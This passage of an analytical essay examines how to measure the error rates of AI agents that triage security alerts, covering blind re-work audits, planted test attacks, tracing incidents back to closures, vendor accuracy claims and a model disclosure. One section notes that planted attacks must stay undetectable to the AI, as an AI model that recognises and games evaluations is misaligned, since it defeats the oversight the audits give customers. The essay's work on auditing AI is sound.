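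A SOC that knew its own share of attacks could put it into the formula. That share was 0.01% at the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied and about 7.5% at Kaspersky. The Hacker News puts the share of genuine risks at 5.8% for alerts about companies' own use of AI. Research datasets usually have a far higher share of attacks than live work. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives an example in which 40% of the test data were true positives.

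Even with the right share, m and r may be wrong for live work because they depend on the kinds of attack. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for weaknesses. AIDA missed 3 of those and 4 of the other 5. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but the overall miss rate of 3.1% is little reassurance for a SOC that mostly worries about attackers already inside its network.

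The scans were also unusually easy to separate from harmless activity. They all set off one of two rules about web server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms. The same program would fail on a live network, because scans that lead nowhere are routine there. Yang and colleagues attribute at least 27% of alerts to failed attack attempts, mostly scanning and password guessing.

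A live SOC might also be unable to run the agent as tested. In the hypothetical week, with 100 attacks among 10,000 alerts, the AWS agent would escalate about 97 attacks and 2,640 harmless alerts. At 20 minutes each, these cases would take analysts more than 900 hours, compared with 167 hours for the 500 cases they handle now. The SOC would probably adjust the agent to escalate less, and the agent would then miss more attacks than it did in the test.

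### Microsoft's 80.1%

One of the more detailed sets of production figures comes from Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which looks for missed threats instead of closing cases. It re-examines security incidents and raises a new alert if it finds attack activity that the existing alerts don't cover. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports a precision of 80.1% over 120 days, meaning that 871 of the 1,088 alerts the agent raised were real threats.

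Customers graded these alerts themselves. Microsoft's documentation explains that the agent's alerts appear in the customer's ordinary queue, where staff can mark them as real or false. The 1,088 are the alerts that staff chose to grade, rather than a random sample. They came from 208 organisations, while tens of thousands have the agent. Microsoft's own experts reviewed 1,764 of the agent's alerts for a different purpose, so customers must have left many ungraded.

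Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that the feedback is "sparse and non-uniformly distributed". They found that the ten most active organisations supplied only 23% of the grades, so a few customers didn't dominate the feedback, but they couldn't tell from this whether people prefer to grade certain alerts. If people were twice as likely to grade a correct alert as a false one, perhaps because a real attack gets more attention, the precision across all alerts would be about 67%. If annoyance made them twice as likely to grade a false one, it would be about 89%. The published interval of 77.6% to 82.3% accounts only for chance variation.

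The agent was also changing. In January, Freitas's *Announcing public preview* (2026) reported customer-validated precision above 85% "in recent months" and explained that Microsoft uses customers' grades to adjust the agent's questions and thresholds. The later figure of 80.1% may cover different months, customers and versions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got worse.

Precision covers only the alerts that the agent raised, so it doesn't measure missed attacks. The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customers had nothing to grade in the other 85%. An agent that raised one correct alert a year and no others would have a precision of 100%, however many attacks it missed.

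Freitas and Gharib therefore ran a separate test with known answers. They took ten complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks, and removed all the alerts from one phase of each attack. The agent then had to find the missing activity in the raw logs. When it ran on GPT-5.4, 97% of its findings were correct, but it found only 66% of the hidden activity. GPT-4.1, which the live agent used during the 120 days, did worse overall on the same test.

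The same gap appears when an AI closes cases. In the hypothetical week, 81 of the 500 escalated cases were attacks, a precision of 16%. Precision would still be 16% if the AI had closed 190 attacks instead of 19.

### What a random sample doesn't fix

A blind audit avoids the self-selected grades in Microsoft's figures, but it still depends on the logs. Yang and colleagues tried to match eleven confirmed attacks at a US supercomputing centre with the alerts from its network monitor. For two of the attacks, the incident reports mentioned alerts that were missing from the alert log. The centre also regularly deletes its largest logs to save space. If 40 of the 475 closures in a weekly audit no longer have usable logs, auditors learn nothing about the roughly 800 closures those 40 represent. Those closures may also include a higher share of attacks than the rest, since intruders sometimes delete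 logs to hide their actions.

Sometimes the logs are complete but wrong or too narrow, so the AI and the analyst can independently make the same mistake. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that 51% of the endpoints found infected in live scans, such as laptops and servers, were already marked as mitigated by their security software. An AI that reads "mitigated" has a reason to close the case, as does an analyst who re-works it from the same record, and neither will discover the infection without examining the machine.

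The AWS agent had a similar limitation. Its main log recorded actions in a cloud account but not the programs running inside a virtual machine. In cases involving malicious files, it uncovered only 18% of the facts that required real investigation, compared with 42% in cases of unauthorised access. It probably missed more than these figures show, because the engineers had already removed facts they thought nobody could reasonably find in the available logs.

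Other attacks produce no case to audit. Four of the eleven attacks in Yang and colleagues' study set off no relevant network alert. The intruders had used valid accounts, and three of the four attacks involved only small thefts of data or a few phishing emails. Account owners discovered two of the four, and other people or tools discovered the rest. An AI that closed alerts perfectly would have missed all four, and so would an audit of its closures. An attack that raises an alert can also escape the audit if neither the AI nor the analyst recognises its method.

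Live cases don't always have one clear answer. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches companies' AI agents for attacks and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers. The reviewers labelled 34% of these sessions as malicious and 49% as false positives. The remaining 17% showed real attack behaviour without malice, mostly from the company's own security testers. The system's precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether those sessions count as correct detections.

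A provider's own analysts usually audit the cases its AI closes. Unlike Microsoft's customers, they might grade a random sample, but their employer has an interest in the result, writes the definitions and settles the disputes. Someone outside the company could check that the sample was drawn at random and adjudicate some of the cases.

### Planting known attacks in the AI's queue

Planted attacks can measure the AI's miss rate directly, but only if they enter the live queue before the AI sees them. Attacks planted later, among the audit cases, test the reviewers instead.

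The coordinator can, with the customer's permission, run a harmless copy of a known attack against a test account on the customer's network. The alert and surrounding logs are genuine, so the AI's searches can find evidence of the attack. If the AI closes the case, the coordinator knows it missed the attack without an analyst having to rework the case. If the AI escalates the case, the coordinator can withdraw it or use it to test the analysts too.

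If the coordinator plants 200 attacks over several months and the AI closes 38 of them, its miss rate on these attacks is 19%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 25%. This interval is much narrower than the 4% to 58% from one error in 475 blind re-works, because every planted case is an attack, compared with only one in 500 closed cases.

The result also provides a second estimate of how many real attacks the AI closed:

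missed attacks = attacks caught × m ÷ (1 − m)

With 81 attacks caught in the week and a miss rate (m) of 19%, the estimated number of missed attacks is 81 × 0.19 ÷ 0.81, or 19. Using the interval for m, the range is about 13 to 27.

The planted attacks must be as difficult as real ones, just as when testing reviewers. If the AI misses 38% of real attacks but only 19% of the planted ones, it has closed about 50 real attacks, far more than the 19 estimated from the planted ones. The coordinator can plant only known attacks, and old ones may be easier to spot. A blind audit avoids this problem because it samples cases the AI actually closed. If the two estimates differ by much more than chance would explain, the planted attacks may be too easy, or the reviewers may be overlooking real ones.

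The AI also must not be able to detect that the attack is a test. One of Sophos's agents checks for penetration tests, so the coordinator would have to keep planted attacks out of any schedule that agent can read. Varying the addresses and accounts would also help. Somebody in the SOC still needs to know about the test, in case an analyst starts disconnecting machines.

### Tracing later incidents back to closures

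A ransom note, stolen data offered for sale or a call from a customer may later reveal an attack that a blind audit can't find. The SOC can then search its closed cases for the accounts, machines and addresses involved, and find out whether the AI had closed a case that was part of the attack.

Yang and colleagues did this for their eleven attacks by matching internet addresses and dates, and found relevant alerts for five. They searched only the day of each attack, and a SOC should look further back. In one of the five, the intruder tried other machines on the network the day before breaking in through a misconfigured database at 3:42 in the morning.

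The evidence comes from outside the audit, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment or on what they could see at the time. It also shows what a wrong closure led to, which an audit verdict can't. But it arrives late, because investigating a confirmed attack at this SOC took 53 days on average. The AI's verdicts and searches therefore have to be kept for at least several months.

Later incidents can't replace a random sample, because many attacks never come to light. The hypothetical AI would close 19 attacks a week, or 247 in 13 weeks. If five surfaced and the SOC traced them back to closed cases, it would know that the AI had missed at least five, but it couldn't tell from that number that there were 242 more.

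### Giving some cases to people from the start

A blind re-work begins after the AI has closed the case, so it can't show what would have happened if a person had handled the alert immediately. The SOC needs a comparison group to find that out. Software can pick 5% of incoming alerts at random, before the AI acts, and send them to analysts who work without it.

Because alerts are assigned at random, the two groups contain much the same kinds of alert. The SOC can compare how many attacks each group uncovers, how long they take to contain and how much damage they do. The time an alert spends waiting for an analyst also matters, because a careful analyst who reaches it two days late may be less useful than an AI that makes more mistakes but answers in minutes.

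However, counting attacks this way is slow. In the hypothetical SOC, 5% is 500 alerts a week, about five of them attacks. Suppose analysts recognise 90% of attacks and the AI 81%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the SOC would need to give analysts about 90,000 alerts, which would take three and a half years.

The SOC can speed this up by having the AI also record a verdict on the alerts in the human group, without showing it to anyone or acting on it. Each alert then has two independent verdicts, and the SOC can count the attacks that one caught and the other missed. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the analysts' and later review establishes which alerts were attacks, about 24,000 alerts would be enough, which would take a little under a year. Analysts would spend 167 hours a week on the 500 alerts, about as much as on the 5% blind audit.

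## What do providers tell customers, and what should a published rate include?

For most customers, a percentage on the provider's website is the only information about how accurate its AI is. No provider appears to publish a disagreement rate from a blind audit, and the percentages they publish measure different things.

Rapid7 published its accuracy figure in the title of *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025). CrowdStrike (2025) announced "over 98% accuracy" for its triage agent, and The Hacker News' *One missed threat per week* (2026) reports 98% for Intezer's. Radiant Security claims 97% accuracy for its AI triage system. Critical Start's *SOC AI*, a page about an MDR service, gives 99.83%.

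| Provider | Figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 99.93% | "Benign alert accuracy", also called "benign alert closure rate" | Definition, sample, period, reviewers |
| CrowdStrike | Over 98% | AI decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own MDR analysts | Number of decisions, period, share of attacks |
| Intezer | 98% | "Verdict accuracy" over 25 million alerts | Definition, number of alerts reviewed |
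| Radiant | 97% | Correct verdicts, malicious or benign, for customers with a "fully deployed instance" | Sample, reviewers, number of customers left out |
| Critical Start | 99.83% | "False Positive Resolution" | Definition, sample, reviewers |

None of the five states whether the people who judged the AI could see its verdicts first.

### What the percentages could mean

Rapid7's figure is the most precise and the hardest to interpret. Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025) describes it as the accuracy of AI-driven triage in general, while a press release from Rapid7 says that the AI "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". In the hypothetical week of 10,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks, these descriptions could lead to very different results:

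| If 99.93% is the share of | Then the AI |
|---|---|
| closed alerts that were harmless | missed about 7 attacks |
| harmless alerts that the AI closed | escalated about 7 harmless alerts, and may have missed any number of attacks |
| all verdicts that were correct | made 7 errors, and all or none of them may have been missed attacks |

The number of alerts behind the figure is just as unclear. An earlier copy of the same page from Rapid7 (2025) put the volume at 4.8 trillion alerts a week. The later copy puts it at more than 8 trillion, but the rate is the same to the second decimal place. The AI may have been that consistent, or Rapid7 may have measured the rate once and kept it. Rapid7 also says that AI triage saves its analysts more than 200 hours a week. If each alert takes five minutes, that is about 2,400 alerts, so nearly all of the trillions must be events that no analyst would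 have opened. An error rate across those events would give a customer very little information about the few thousand that a person used to investigate.

CrowdStrike is clearer about what it counts. A footnote defines accuracy as how often the AI's triage decisions match those of its MDR team, and in a blog post published the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) calls the figure an "agreement rate". The figure is therefore closer to a raw agreement rate than to a confirmed one. In the hypothetical week, 2% disagreement would be 200 alerts, which could include every attack. CrowdStrike also trained the AI on millions of its analysts' past decisions, so the AI may agree with them partly because it has learned their mistakes. The first figure covered only alerts from laptops, servers and similar machines. By December 2025, CrowdStrike was also reporting over 98% for identity and cloud alerts. It describes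 its benchmark as transparent but gives no counts for any of the three alert types.

Intezer has published more detail than the others, but two accounts of its 2024 results seem to define the same accuracy figure differently. Tevet's account describes the 93.45% accuracy on threats as the AI's "ability to correctly identify real threats", which sounds like the share of real threats the AI recognised and would put the miss rate at 6.55%. Intezer's *2024 in Review* applies the same 93.45% to the alerts that the AI escalated, which would make it the share of escalations that were right. The same page reports that the AI resolved 68.40% of alerts as needing no action, with 97.68% accuracy.

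The difference between the two readings is large. Under the second, out of every 10,000 alerts the AI would close 6,840, about 159 of them wrongly, and escalate 381, about 356 of them correctly. If all 159 wrong closures were real threats, the AI would have missed 159 of 515 real threats, or 31%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors may have been minor, such as unwanted advertising software. This calculation leaves out the other 28% of alerts, which got "suspicious or inconclusive" verdicts and recommendations for further analysis. People presumably had to do that analysis, so the 3.81% escalation rate may understate their workload.

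The newer 98% accuracy figure has no such breakdown. An Intezer press release from November 2025 attributes it to reports from enterprises using the product, while The Hacker News applies it to the 25 million alerts in Intezer's own dataset. The Hacker News also uses the wrong denominator when it argues against SOCs ignoring minor alerts. It says that 1% of an average organisation's 450,000 yearly alerts is about 54 missed threats, but the 1% was a share of confirmed incidents, and 1% of the alerts would be 4,500. At 98% accuracy, though, Intezer's AI would get 9,000 verdicts a year wrong at the same organisation, and the article doesn't say how many of those would be missed threats.

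Tevet promises customers "detailed performance metrics" from Intezer's weekly sample. Those metrics could include everything the public figures lack, so a prospective customer should ask for the counts behind each percentage and whether the reviews were blind.

Other providers publish no accuracy figure. Sophos reports speed (89 seconds from case creation to a fully automated response) and the share of work its AI handles. Dropzone AI tracks and clearly defines precision, the share of escalated alerts that needed a person, and recall, the share of malicious alerts that the AI escalated. It says it puts recall first because missed threats do more harm, but it publishes neither figure. Bortoluzzi gives no rejection rates for InfoGuard either.

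### Should providers publish an error rate?

Customers can sometimes look at individual closures. Rapid7, for example, shows customers which inputs led the AI to close an alert, which helps if they already suspect a particular closure was wrong. But customers won't read 9,500 closures a week, and doing so would repeat the work they pay the provider to do.

Customers seem to want performance figures. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 commissioned from the research firm Omdia. Asked what they expect from an MDR provider that uses AI, 55% wanted to see how the AI makes decisions and 52% wanted regular updates on its performance and accuracy.

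Customers' experience may also fall short of the advertised figures. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, only 30% of the teams using AI said its verdicts agree with an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put agreement between 70% and 89%, and 22% put it between 50% and 69%. These are users' estimates for many products, including some built in-house, and Prophet sells a competing product. Still, most of those teams report agreement well below 98%. About 40% of the teams using AI have senior analysts spot-check a sample of verdicts, and 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures.

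Customers could also use a published rate to negotiate contract terms. Critical Start tells buyers to distrust benchmarks that vendors run on workloads they choose themselves, and to ask for commitments in writing. That is good advice, but the commitments Critical Start offers cover how it handles each alert, and a provider can follow a procedure exactly and still reach the wrong verdict. With a published rate, a customer could ask for a lower fee, or the right to end the contract early, if confirmed errors stayed above an agreed level for two quarters.

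Providers reasonably object that small samples can make equally good providers look different. If two providers have a true false omission rate of 0.2% and each re-works 475 closures a week, they will report different error rates in about two weeks out of three. One might publish 0% and the other 0.42%, and a buyer who ranked them on those figures would be relying on chance. The solution is to publish counts and an uncertainty interval, and to use a quarter's results for comparisons.

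Publishing a list of the alert types the AI gets wrong might also show attackers where it is weak, which is a serious objection, especially before engineers have fixed the cause. The objection is much weaker for an overall rate, since an attacker can do very little with the knowledge that 0.2% of closures are wrong. A provider can put the totals on its website and give customers the breakdown in confidence. Some of the breakdown may leak, because an attacker can be a customer too, but customers exposed to a weakness have a strong claim to know about it.

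The objection I would expect to matter most inside a company is that honesty loses sales.

 

AVLab's *Cyber Transparency Audit* (2025) argues for disclosure but concedes that companies which disclose may face public criticism. A provider that admitted to missing 17% of attacks would look much worse than one that advertised 99.93%, even if the second missed more. One provider can't solve this alone, but large customers could by requiring every bidder to fill in the same form. Insurers have a motive to do the same, since they pay when an attack gets through. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has bought Wirespeed.

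Wirespeed comes closest to reporting audit results to customers. According to Reynolds, each customer can see every defect that reviewers found in its cases, including the minor ones. MalcomVetter urges other companies to share their results the same way. But a list of defects doesn't show how many cases reviewers checked, so a customer who received one email about a missed threat last year can't tell whether it came from a review of 50 cases or 5,000.

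### How publication changes the audit

According to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, "anytime a metric becomes a target, it changes behavior". A provider can lower its published error rate without improving its AI or lying.

Leaving closures out of the sample can make the published rate too low. Suppose 10 of the 19 missed attacks in the hypothetical week are among the 500 high-risk closures. If the provider excludes those closures because senior analysts "already look after them", the false omission rate falls from 0.20% to 0.10%. Radiant's restriction to fully deployed customers may have a similar effect. Radiant says that accuracy depends on how much the AI knows about a customer's environment, so the customers Radiant leaves out are probably the ones with the most errors. Providers should therefore state, alongside the rate, which closures were excluded from sampling and how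 many there were.

Definitions are even easier to adjust. A provider can count "cannot tell" as agreement, or decide that an attack the firewall blocked was never a threat. Either rule may be defensible, but a provider that adopts one during a bad quarter will report a lower disagreement rate. The remedy is to date every change of definition and publish the rate under both the old and new rules for a while.

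Adjudication leaves more room for judgment. If reviewers re-work 6,175 closures in a quarter and adjudicators confirm 11 misses, the confirmed error rate is 0.18%. If the adjudicators, who work for the provider, instead decide that 4 of the 11 were differences of interpretation, the rate is 0.11%. Each of the four decisions might look fair on its own. If the provider also publishes the raw disagreement rate, customers can see whether the confirmed rate is falling while the raw rate holds steady, which would be a reason to ask for the disputed cases.

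Escalating more cases also lowers the error rate, because the AI then closes only the easy ones. Where escalated alerts go back to the customer's own team, as they do at Intezer, the provider gets a lower error rate by giving the customer's staff more work. Providers should always publish the error rate with the escalation rate and the estimated miss rate.

### Food assistance and a rate that was too low

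The United States has long published an error rate under this kind of pressure for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and the federal Department of Agriculture oversees those agencies.

Every month, reviewers in each state draw a random sample of households and reinvestigate whether the benefit was right. Federal reviewers re-check part of that sample, and the department uses the differences between the state and federal findings to adjust the state's figure. It then publishes a payment error rate for each state and for the country. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together and ignores errors below a dollar threshold. States with persistently high rates face financial penalties. Until the law changed in 2018, states with low or much improved rates could also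 receive bonuses.

The agency that made the original decisions also reviewed them, and money depended on the result. In a September 2015 audit, the department's inspector general found that states had used consultants and error-review committees to explain errors away instead of reporting them. The inspector general concluded that the published error rate was too low and that federal oversight had not prevented this.

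The department then examined every state's procedures and found problems with the data in 42 of 53 agencies. It published no national rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The rate rose from 3.66% for 2014 to 6.30% for 2017. The department had revised the process in between, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from more errors and how much from more honest counting. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews.

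SNAP's federal re-check resembles an outside adjudicator who sees a sample of a provider's finished reviews. It can catch a wrong conclusion in a file, but it is much less effective when reviewers have influenced what went into the file before handing it over. An outside auditor of an AI should therefore draw cases from the full list of closures and copy the logs before the provider's reviewers begin.

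Without a published SNAP error rate and the underlying case records, the inspector general would have had much less to investigate, so SNAP is not an argument against publication. It does suggest that bonuses and penalties should wait until someone independent has tested the audit. The stakes for states will rise again from fiscal year 2028, when a 2025 law will make a state's share of benefit costs depend on its error rate.

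### Outside audits of security verdicts

Outside audits of published verdicts already exist in computer security, though of files, not cases. Xcitium, a security company, publishes weekly counts of previously unknown files that its system has judged clean, unwanted or malicious. For the first quarter of 2025, MRG Effitas' *Audit of Xcitium Transparency Page* (2025) drew 385 files at random from 948,567 that Xcitium had judged clean, and analysed them with third-party services and, where necessary, by hand. Xcitium earned the audit's certificate, which is awarded only if no file in the sample is found to be malicious or unwanted and Xcitium's recorded infection rate is zero.

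An outsider drew the audit's sample at random, a safeguard the providers' accuracy figures lack. But finding no harmful files in a sample of 385 rules out only error rates above about 0.8%, so up to 7,400 of the "clean" files could still have been harmful. MRG Effitas chose the sample size for a margin of error of five percentage points, which is far too wide for measuring an error that should be rare. It doesn't state whether its analysts knew which set a file came from.

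In its audit of the same company for the next quarter, AVLab instead confirmed that Xcitium's records showed no infections, and ran several files on a test machine to see whether the records were authentic. These checks provide evidence that the data were real, but little evidence that the verdicts were right. The audit also gives two totals for the unknown files in the same period, 988,956 and 910,869, without explaining the difference. A customer reading an outside audit still has to ask what the auditor re-worked and how much of it.

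### A legal duty to report errors

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except most small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must explain what the tools are for, describe the safeguards, and provide "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

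The law doesn't define an error or require a random sample, let alone a blind one. A platform could, for example, count as errors only the removals that it reversed after users appealed. That count would leave out users who didn't appeal, and it would include almost none of the harmful posts that the AI cleared. A user whose post is cleared has no reason to complain. Someone who reported the post can, but a harmful post that nobody reported stays out of the count. A security provider that calculated its error rate from customers' complaints would also leave out the misses that nobody discovered.

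The breakdown by language is a better model. An AI that moderates well in English may do badly in Maltese, and an overall average would hide this because so few posts are in Maltese. The equivalent for a SOC is a breakdown by alert type or log source.

### A model disclosure

Here is what a provider could publish for the hypothetical week. The example assumes that reviewers occasionally make mistakes, and the one confirmed miss is the forwarding rule in the accountant's mailbox.

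| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 received; the AI closed 9,500 and escalated 500 |
| Sample | 475 closures (5%), drawn at random from all 9,500 under a rule fixed in advance |
| Blinding | Reviewers saw no AI verdict, notes or case status, and worked the sample mixed with escalated cases. They guessed the AI's decision correctly 55% of the time, about what the mix would explain |
| First verdicts | 460 harmless, 10 real threats, 5 "cannot tell" |
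| Raw disagreement rate | 2.1%, or 3.2% if "cannot tell" counts as disagreement |
| Adjudication | All 15 disputed or undecided cases and 40 of the agreed ones; 1 missed attack confirmed, 2 cases unresolved because their logs were gone |
| Confirmed error rate | 1 in 475, or 0.21% (95% Wilson interval 0.04% to 1.18%) |
| Estimated miss rate | 20%, from 81 attacks caught and about 20 missed (4% to 58%) |
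| Last 13 weeks | 11 confirmed errors in 6,175 re-works, or 0.18% (0.10% to 0.32%); estimated miss rate 17% (10% to 27%) |
| Reviewers' accuracy | They recognised 54 of 60 planted attacks; the rates above are not corrected for this |
| Mix of closures | Sign-ins 40%, phishing 35%, laptops and servers 15%, cloud 10% |
| Changes | None to the model, prompts or closing threshold in 13 weeks; engineers corrected the mailbox search on Thursday |
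| Who did the work | The provider's analysts re-worked the cases; an outside firm drew the sample and adjudicated |

The weekly miss rate is too uncertain to use by itself, but a reader who saw only the 0.21% would probably assume the AI catches almost everything. Only the 13-week row is suitable for comparing providers, and only if the providers count cases in the same way and receive similar alerts.

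The two unresolved cases need their own entry. If both were attacks, the week's error rate would be 0.63%, three times the published figure.

Once the mailbox search was corrected, analysts would look for other closures that relied on the faulty version, and might find two more missed attacks. The provider should tell the affected customers and report those two separately from the random sample in its next publication. It should also give the date of the correction, so that nobody later credits the model with an improvement that came from repairing the search.

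Each customer should get a second, private table showing its own closures, the number re-worked and any errors found. A small customer's row for the latest week would usually read "5 re-worked, no errors", so the provider can add the pooled result for customers with the same email system.

A provider with room for only two sentences on its website could write, "In the last 13 weeks, analysts who couldn't see the AI's verdicts re-worked 6,175 of the 123,500 cases it had closed, and we confirmed 11 missed attacks. We estimate that the AI missed between 10% and 27% of all attacks." If a later incident exposes another wrong closure from those weeks, the provider should add it to the original entry with the date of discovery and leave the first figures in place.
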